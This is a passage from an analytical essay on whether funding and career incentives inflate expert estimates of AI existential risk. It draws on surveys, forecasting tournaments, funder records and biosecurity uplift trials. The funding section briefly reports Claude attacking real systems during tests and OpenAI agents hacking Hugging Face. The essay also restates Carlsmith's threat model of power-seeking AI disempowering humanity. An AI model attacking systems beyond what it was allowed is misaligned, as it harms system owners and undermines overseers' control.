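On the general question, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling makes the trend look more dramatic than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, already gave answers of 10% or more in 2023.

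It is also unclear what AI researchers stand to gain from a high estimate. Most of them build AI, and they could lose work under strict regulation, so their 10% deserves more weight than the summit's 25% by the reasoning about statements against interest. But a field that might end the world also sounds important, which can help it attract students and money.

### Comparing people by employer

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

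The gap between safety researchers and academics is about 1.4 standard deviations. Briefly assigning people to a side produced much smaller gaps, of a quarter of a standard deviation among debaters and at most 0.85 among forensic experts, so something else probably contributes, such as selection or years of immersion in the field. However, only seven safety researchers seem to have answered these questions, since every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was based. The difference between academics and industry is small enough to be due to chance.

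Field found that the least worried people were also the least familiar with the theory. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that safety advocates should explain the basic concepts better. But people who find an idea far-fetched when they first hear it are unlikely to read more about it, so the same pattern would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind.

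Larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, but only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities. Portfolio notes that Grace's survey probably also under-represents staff at these companies, because they now publish less at the venues she samples from.

University jobs don't guarantee moderate estimates either. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody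 knew enough to give a number. The three professors' salaries presumably don't depend on their views about extinction, but three people are a small sample.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put Grace's question to 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the median from her 2024 survey. Although language models draw no salary, their agreement with human researchers is not an independent check. They learn from what people write, including news reports of Grace's surveys, and the companies that train them have a stake in what the models say about danger.

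### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the relevant fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accuracy as well as explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants with opposing views had a reason to listen to each other, and nobody earned more for a high estimate of risk than for a low one.

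Months of debate changed few minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Among all participants except seven who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Paying everyone for accuracy didn't remove the gap between AI experts and superforecasters, but that is little evidence about its cause. In the earlier experiments, larger prizes for accuracy mostly failed to reduce people's bias toward their own side. The experts also still had whatever incentives their careers gave them. And if the two groups started from different beliefs because different kinds of people become AI experts and superforecasters, a prize for accuracy would give neither group a reason to change its forecasts.

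Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Of the four about AI progress, three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and one was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

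| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If working in a field led people to exaggerate what AI can do, the experts should have expected too much progress. They expected too little, and the superforecasters expected even less. Multiplying each column gives the probability that each group would have assigned to all four results if the results had been independent. The ratio is

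(0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086) / (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023) ≈ 65,

so the results would favour the experts' forecasts by 65 to 1. The results were not independent, though, because the same advance in language models lay behind most of them. If they count as one surprise of average size, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple forecast of no change. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real amount was 0.01 million. So the experts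 may simply expect a lot to happen in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a person who followed the most accurate forecasters wouldn't know whether to worry more or less. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

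### Eighty hours of argument

The tournament's participants had many dangers to discuss, so they may have failed to agree because they were rushed. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of superforecasters and experts, some sceptical and some concerned, to work only on AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each person spent between 25 and 100 hours on it. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group, and both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

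The two sides still disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, for the median pair with one participant from each side, on the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 should narrow the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

The project is evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments. It also weakens one explanation of the quality gap between the two sides, since these sceptics worked hard once they had a reason to. But it can't show whether the money matters. If two people know the same arguments, expect much the same from the next few years, and still differ by 20 points, most of their disagreement must come from what they believed at the start, and Little proved that a difference in starting beliefs can look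 identical to a motive.

Joe Carlsmith's estimate shows how small differences of this kind add up. In 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, he divided the case for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
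- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40%).
- Some of the dangerous ones will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
- This will grow until almost all of humanity has lost power (40%).
- That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. Superforecasters who later considered the same premises ended with a lower total, without having to reject any of them. Lowering each of Carlsmith's probabilities by a quarter reduces the total to 0.9%, because 0.75 to the sixth power is about 0.18. Nobody could show from the evidence available in 2021 that 40% was right for the third premise and 30% was wrong, so a forecaster's motives could have shifted the estimate considerably in either direction.

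In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%. His employer was funding work on AI risk, but this one revision is almost no evidence about his motives, because someone who starts at 5% and updates honestly can have up to an even chance of reaching 10% at some point.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts saw a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. It contrasts these figures with an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 25% chance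 of human extinction within a few decades.

If the yearly risk stayed the same after 2050, the experts' 2% would become about 6% by 2100. That is well below the summit's 25%, although the two figures are for different events. An AI takeover that didn't kill many people would count toward the summit's figure but not the panel's.

The institute also runs an automated dashboard on which AI models forecast the same kinds of disaster. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models' forecast probability of AI killing about a billion people was under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%. Harford points out that the dashboard usefully includes smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths, which people can observe and which may offer evidence about the larger ones.

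Some forecasts may also be low because the forecasters expect governments to act. A reader of Hanania's essay argued that some optimists probably assume someone will ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their figures as a reason to leave AI alone. A researcher's 20% and a forecaster's 2% could differ only because the first is the risk if nobody acts and the second is the risk after people have acted.

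Arvind Narayanan, who advises the expert panel, and Sayash Kapoor still think no method can produce a reliable probability of extinction from AI. They reissued their earlier essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the 2026 estimates are no more rigorous than those from 2024 and that forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone. Their criticism applies equally to low estimates, such as a superforecaster's 0.38%, which looks precise but comes from a method nobody has validated.

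### Are the companies' warnings a plot?

In 2026 the heads of AI companies gave louder warnings about their own products, and many commentators called this marketing. That October the blogger Scott Alexander answered them on Astral Codex Ten. He described three versions of the accusation: companies want AI to sound powerful, they want to distract people from present harms, or they want rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

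Alexander's first argument is that experts with no ties to big companies are just as worried. He cites Grace's 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. This is good evidence that company shares don't explain the high estimates, since so many people without shares give them. It doesn't quite show that these experts are just as worried, because Grace's survey has few people from the leading companies to compare with the rest. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023. And the argument doesn't rule out selection or other reasons a whole field's estimates could be too high.

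Alexander also argues that financial stakes in AI companies can't have created their leaders' worries about AI, because the worries came before the companies. Amodei was discussing the danger with other AI safety enthusiasts in 2013, when he had no job in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before starting OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

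These early statements fit selection of people very well, because someone who thinks AI could end the world must also think it will be extremely powerful, and so has more reason than most to start an AI company. The statements can't show whether owning a company later changed the estimate, because none of the three passages contains a probability to compare with Amodei's 25%. They also can't rule out selective reporting, since a leader could have sincerely believed in the danger for a decade and still choose to talk about it most when it helps the business.

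A third line of evidence is that some people gave up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Both were ready to lose their shares, so neither can have been trying to raise their value. But people who leave and warn publicly make the news, and nobody has counted those who left because they stopped believing in the danger.

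Alexander adds that such a plot would be very stupid. That would be a reason for a company not to adopt it as a strategy, but someone can accept everything he says and still suspect an unconscious bias.

These arguments don't address the salaries of nonprofit staff. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Christiano founded one that works on AI safety. Both organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious. Leaving a company removes one incentive to bias an estimate but may replace it with an incentive to bias it upward, which is what critics of funded causes worry about.

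### What people gain by saying a number

Critics and defenders of the field disagree about how strong its incentives are. Within AI companies, raising alarm doesn't seem to help people advance. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*, published by The Standard, describes interviews collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which current and former staff said that the companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution. The staff also insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, which responds to the charge of lying but leaves open whether they are biased.

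SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. That is an honourable reason to stay, but it also means that, by his own principles, he would have to give up his salary if he decided the danger was negligible.

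The interviews are not a fair sample. Palisade found people through its own contacts, members of safety teams were over-represented, and Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded.

Forecasters can gain more than a salary. Harford writes that people also make predictions to attract attention and build a reputation, and that a prediction can do this without coming true. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, used a method that didn't work especially well, but he did well by advertising the forecasts that had succeeded. Unpaid bloggers can want attention as much as professionals do, so comparing paid and unpaid people would miss this incentive.

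Executives may already be understating their risk estimates in public. Coxon said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one former employee's account, and he named nobody. If he is right, company leaders publicly give lower estimates than they believe, and correcting for their interests should raise those figures, not reduce them. The surveys and the tournament are less exposed to this problem because they publish medians rather than named individual estimates.

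## Financial records and publications in AI-risk research

Financial records show who pays the people whose beliefs surveys record. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and media who has criticised the field for years, counted $2.879 billion in funding for groups concerned with existential risk from AI. About 71% (roughly $2 billion) came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Techdirt put the comparable figure at half a billion dollars in 2023, and Roytburg (2025) reported more than $1 billion by November 2025 in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

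Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. A total for all of them combines the salary of a mathematician trying to prove that an AI system is safe with the cost of a campaign to ban such systems. The $2.879 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone spent on alarming the public, though it is a reasonable guide to how many incomes depend on the cause.

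Coefficient Giving's own figures have grown even faster. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace of more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for grant seekers, compares Coefficient with other donors, but many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and some money appears twice.

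| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient supplied a little under three-quarters of the money in 2025, close to Weiss-Blatt's 71%. Its share would fall to about 56% in 2026.

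Some other totals are much less careful. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and had $37.8 billion more in pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's account of this deceptive. The $37.8 billion is exactly what Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated for Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. They promised it to charity in general, so the money could go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. The $5.9 billion is close to the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes since it began, including global health and farm animals.

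In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI with "propaganda money". As evidence, he cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed.

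The funder's reply explains its own opinion but doesn't show whether its grants have influenced anyone else's. Sacks's polls don't show that either, because China and America differ in many ways besides their charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. Those worries now seem less separate from the billionaires' concerns. In a poll reproduced in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But by then OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, so paid messages weren't all that voters had heard about AI risk.

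### Which way the money pushes

People who speak about AI risk have several kinds of income, and some of them could gain from either a high or a low estimate. Sacks, however, described all the money as pushing in one direction.

| Who | What brings in money | Likely push on public estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of safety nonprofits | Grants from donors who fear AI | Up |
| Outside evaluators | Donations, plus access to companies' models | Up for AI in general, down for companies that grant access |
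| AI company staff with shares | A higher share price | Down if rules would hurt sales, up if fear makes the product look powerful or the rules hurt rivals |
| Donors with AI shares | Growth of AI companies | Mixed |
| Industry campaign groups | AI investors and executives | Down |

Nonprofit staff have the clearest incentive, and it has probably grown. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets, partly so they can pay higher salaries to compete for talent. This probably weakens defenders' old argument that staff could earn several times as much elsewhere. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

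But Coefficient also reports a shortage of people to work on promising projects. A good researcher who publicly halved a risk estimate could probably keep working in the field, since half of a large risk would still be worth reducing. The financial incentive to keep estimates high is stronger for someone who concludes that the risk is negligible.

Money can also affect a field without changing its risk estimates. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, with "every incentive to guard their turf" as new donations arrive. A group can guard its turf whether it puts the risk at 2% or 50%.

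The evidence that money pushes AI companies' risk estimates down is fairly strong. Leading the Future, a political fund that set out to discourage AI regulation, began with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But by October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes rival safety funds as a major force. Hashim and Irwin both work for Transformer, whose publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets much of its money from Coefficient.

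Anthropic has both emphasized and played down AI risk. After its model Claude attacked real systems during tests, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discusses this alongside decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned firms. Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. It might have done so because it believes the danger is real, or because it can afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals can't, and the donation alone doesn't show which.

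The opposite accusation is that AI companies promote fear of extinction because it suits them. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that executives more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in a secret meeting. It describes a European politician who repeated the extinction warning in 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. So a warning about extinction doesn't necessarily lead to rules that burden the companies.

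Zvi replies that companies that wanted the publicity wouldn't discourage their own staff from discussing extinction. That is decent evidence against a deliberate marketing plan. Scott Alexander's point that the executives were worried before they owned AI companies also counts against it. Neither argument rules out a mixed strategy, in which a chief executive speaks about the danger in general terms and employees keep quiet about their own product.

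AI company employees who own shares have a financial stake in these arguments, and some have tried to give it up. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, Coxon pledged in November 2026 to donate his equity.

### Donors who own AI shares

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India, in *Change agents*, that they did this to send any profit to charity and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

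Moving the shares ended the couple's personal gain, but a donor who wants to give money away still prefers to have more of it. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass built a much larger accusation on this incentive, describing a feedback loop (Bass 2026). He argues that as Anthropic grows, the foundation's shares gain value, so it can fund more warnings about AI and more evaluators to address the dangers they describe. In his account, the warnings also make the models seem more powerful, which helps Anthropic grow. Bass holds that the alarm would get louder "independent of objective facts".

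One of the evaluators Bass accuses is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Bass wrote that it was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has declined other donations to protect its impartiality. It does accept large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR announced $71 million of new commitments in six months. The same article confirms that Coefficient supplied most of the Tarbell Center's funding as of 2025.

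Bass's central number is an upper limit. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, 0.8% is worth $7.7 billion, which is how Bass arrived at a fifteenfold rise. But investors valued the whole company at $183 billion in September 2025, so its value rose only about fivefold. A stake worth $500 million at that earlier valuation was about 0.27% of the company and would have been worth about $2.6 billion by May.

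Bass also says the shares are most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest tax filing, which doesn't list Anthropic by name. Tuna and Moskovitz have about $11 billion more of their own and intend to give most of it away. Even at $7.7 billion, the shares would be a little over a quarter of all that money. Coefficient could therefore survive Anthropic's collapse, but with less to spend.

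Bass hasn't shown that any of this changed an assessment. If METR were biased, we would expect it to report that AI in general is dangerous and that Anthropic handles it well. In autumn 2026 METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, which either an honest or a biased evaluator could have done. Comparing METR's judgements of Anthropic with its judgements of similar models from OpenAI, in which the foundation holds no stake, would be more informative.

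Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first big funding round, is the main funder of another evaluator, SaferAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that a drug evaluator would have to disclose such ties, but no regulator requires this in AI. SaferAI has also downgraded its ratings three times, so Tallinn's money evidently didn't guarantee praise. Tallinn also funds work on speed limits, off-switches and other restrictions on AI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and these restrictions would probably reduce the value of his shares.

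### After the listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a value of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, which would be worth $75 billion. Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each of the seven co-founders held about 1.8% of the company. If that is still right, the 80% of their holdings that they have pledged would be worth about $150 billion. Spending 1% of that on AI safety each year would exceed what Coefficient expects to spend on it in 2026. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding.

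Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donations from Anthropic and OpenAI could reach around $40 billion a year across all causes. He denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both "pretty leveraged into AI", and asks what would happen to the field if AI companies lost 80% of their value.

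This link makes it harder to find bias in the records. If AI systems improve quickly, investors pay more for AI shares, so safety donors have more to give. Researchers see the same improvements and honestly raise their estimates of the risk. Funding and estimates then rise together, although neither caused the other. The head of Coefficient's AI grantmaking lists the companies' unprecedented revenue growth among the reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, and that growth also raised the value of the shares. A crash would lower both funding and risk estimates. Safety funding and p(doom) are therefore probably strongly correlated, but the correlation would be almost no evidence that financial incentives inflate the estimates.

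The donors need a high risk estimate less than the people they fund do. The largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving so far has gone to global health, and if AI proved harmless they could put the rest there too. Berger recalls that Coefficient became interested in AI about ten years ago because it offered "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A funder who reasons this way will pay for the work whether the estimated risk is 1% or 20%.

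Coefficient also employed people to check its reasons. Joe Carlsmith joined its Worldview Investigations team in 2019 to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls a summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Each, if true, was a reason to spend more on AI, so the team at least knew which answers would justify the programme. Yet Carlsmith's first estimate of the risk was only about 5%, and his employer published it. He now works for Anthropic, where he helps design Claude's character.

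### Paying for messages

Some donations directly fund efforts to alarm people about AI. Groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have worked with influencers and video makers to spread warnings about superhuman AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*. AIGSI, a smaller campaign group, asks donors to pay for targeted adverts and a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous. The group records which arguments work best on which kinds of people. Users rated how far the chatbot had changed their minds on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and the average was nearly 5.

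The AIGSI figure is weak evidence of persuasion, because people chose to click on the advert and there was no comparison group. It is no evidence of inflated estimates, because the campaigners already believed in the danger and were paying to publicise it, as a charity does when it advertises famine relief. A sponsored video can still distort what the public hears, since a group that tests its arguments on people will keep the persuasive ones and drop the rest, even if the ones it drops are stronger. Making the case every day may also raise campaigners' own estimates, if they resemble the debaters who convinced themselves while preparing a speech.

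### Fear of offending funders

If researchers are afraid to publish criticism, a donor can bias a field without asking for higher risk estimates. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk*, which criticised the methods of existential risk research and the influence of a few people on the field. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Cremer wrote that they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear that it might offend funders. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

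Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether those fears were justified. Their account is good evidence that people in the field were afraid, but much weaker evidence that a funder had punished or would punish anyone. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied publicly that he was sorry and offered to fund more criticism. The paper didn't argue that the risks were small, and Kemp has since argued that researchers pay too little attention to catastrophic climate change.

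In January 2023, about ten members of the effective altruism movement anonymously published a critique of it. Most of them worked on existential risk, and many depended on short-term grants. They thought the movement welcomed shallow criticism, which suggests technical improvements, and they distinguished this from deep criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions. Funders had said they valued different opinions, but the critics didn't trust this, because grantmakers and leading scholars knew each other well and a rejected applicant's views might reach every other donor.

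Their best example was an essay entered in a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement. It discussed the movement's financial conflicts of interest, including its reliance on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The author used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, and the essay won nothing. A few months later, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. However, one overlooked entry could be bad luck, and a contest that invites criticism of its sponsors is some evidence of openness. Prizes for opposing arguments are among the safeguards that funders have tried.

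Even without punishment, fear of offending funders could lead authors to leave reassuring results unpublished, which would be selective reporting. Nobody knows how many results, if any, researchers have withheld for this reason. Cremer and Kemp, and the anonymous authors, described trouble with criticism of the movement but gave no case of someone suppressing a low estimate.

Funders may also penalise people for being too alarmed. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient of refusing it money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer predicts that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, will get little of the money from Anthropic's shares. It expects more to go to groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible.

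Coefficient might have refused PauseAI because it thinks protests don't work, so one rejected applicant's complaint doesn't prove a motive. Still, the pattern fits the position of a donor who owns part of an AI company and pays for safety research. That donor is most comfortable if the risk is large enough to deserve attention but small enough for the company to carry on. If grants reward estimates in that range, they would raise the estimates of people who see almost no danger and lower those of people who think disaster is nearly certain. Estimates would cluster in the middle, and a study that looked only for inflated estimates could miss the bias.

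### Papers without control groups

Published studies give a more concrete way to look for bias than rumours about funding. In November 2023 the blogger 1a3orn examined the bioterrorism evidence used to support a proposal to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The essay, *Propaganda or Science*, followed the relevant citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with funding from Open Philanthropy.

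The trail mostly ended in two places. Anthropic had described worrying tests of its own models but hadn't released the data. The rest depended on a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The organisers didn't give another group an hour with a search engine. They could therefore show that chatbots gave the students information, but not that the students had gained an advantage. What matters for policy is usually called uplift:

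uplift = success with AI and the internet − success with the internet alone.

The exercise measured only the first term. Leaving out the second can make AI look more dangerous but never less, because a success rate can't be below zero. Another paper, published while 1a3orn was writing the essay, had the same flaw. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all the papers the essay criticised, and 1a3orn accused it of paying for advocacy in the form of research.

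The criticism of the method is sound, but it doesn't show how common the fault was in funded research. 1a3orn began with one policy paper, and people who write policy papers cite whatever supports their proposal. Studies without a control group are also quicker and cheaper, so small teams in any field often do them first. But readers saw the uncontrolled results presented as evidence for a law, which is selective reporting even if every author was sincere.

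Researchers have since run at least five trials with proper control groups. OpenAI and RAND, a think tank that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, each published one in January 2024, and Anthropic published one in 2025. In 2026 the research group Active Site reported a trial in a real laboratory, and the company Scale AI published one with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that Coefficient supports.

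| Trial | What people did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams wrote plans over seven weeks, which experts rated | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students did written tasks | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups did a written planning task | Average score of 63% against 25% |
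| Active Site, 2026 | 153 beginners did laboratory work | 5.2% finished all the core tasks against 6.6% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Beginners answered difficult written questions | About four times as accurate |

RAND's result is the clearest test of 1a3orn's accusation. In October 2023, the same researchers issued an interim report on chatbot answers that looked helpful to an attacker. The report had no comparison group, and newspapers presented it as a warning. Three months later, the researchers published the controlled result, which undercut that warning. A group that only wanted to please an alarmed donor could have stopped after the first report. However, the trial had only about a dozen teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

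The two company trials reported opposite results. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find little uplift, and the critic Gary Marcus argued that an overly strict statistical correction had hidden a real effect. Anthropic had the same reason, yet it reported a large effect and tightened the safeguards on its new model, which made the model more expensive to run. If statements against interest are more credible, Anthropic's result deserves more weight than a similar one from a campaign group, although the groups in Anthropic's trial had only about ten people each.

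Active Site's finding was unwelcome in a field that had warned about chatbots for three years. Four people finished with AI and five without, too few to show much about AI's effect on finishing. The trial had about 76 people in each group and would have needed about 320 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Those with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

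In the later trials, AI generally helped people a good deal with written work and much less, if at all, with hands-on work. Groups with similar funders and similar worries published both kinds of result. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that this funding produces only frightening papers, but these five trials were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show what usually happens.

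### A result that nobody wanted

In July 2025 METR published a study of 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

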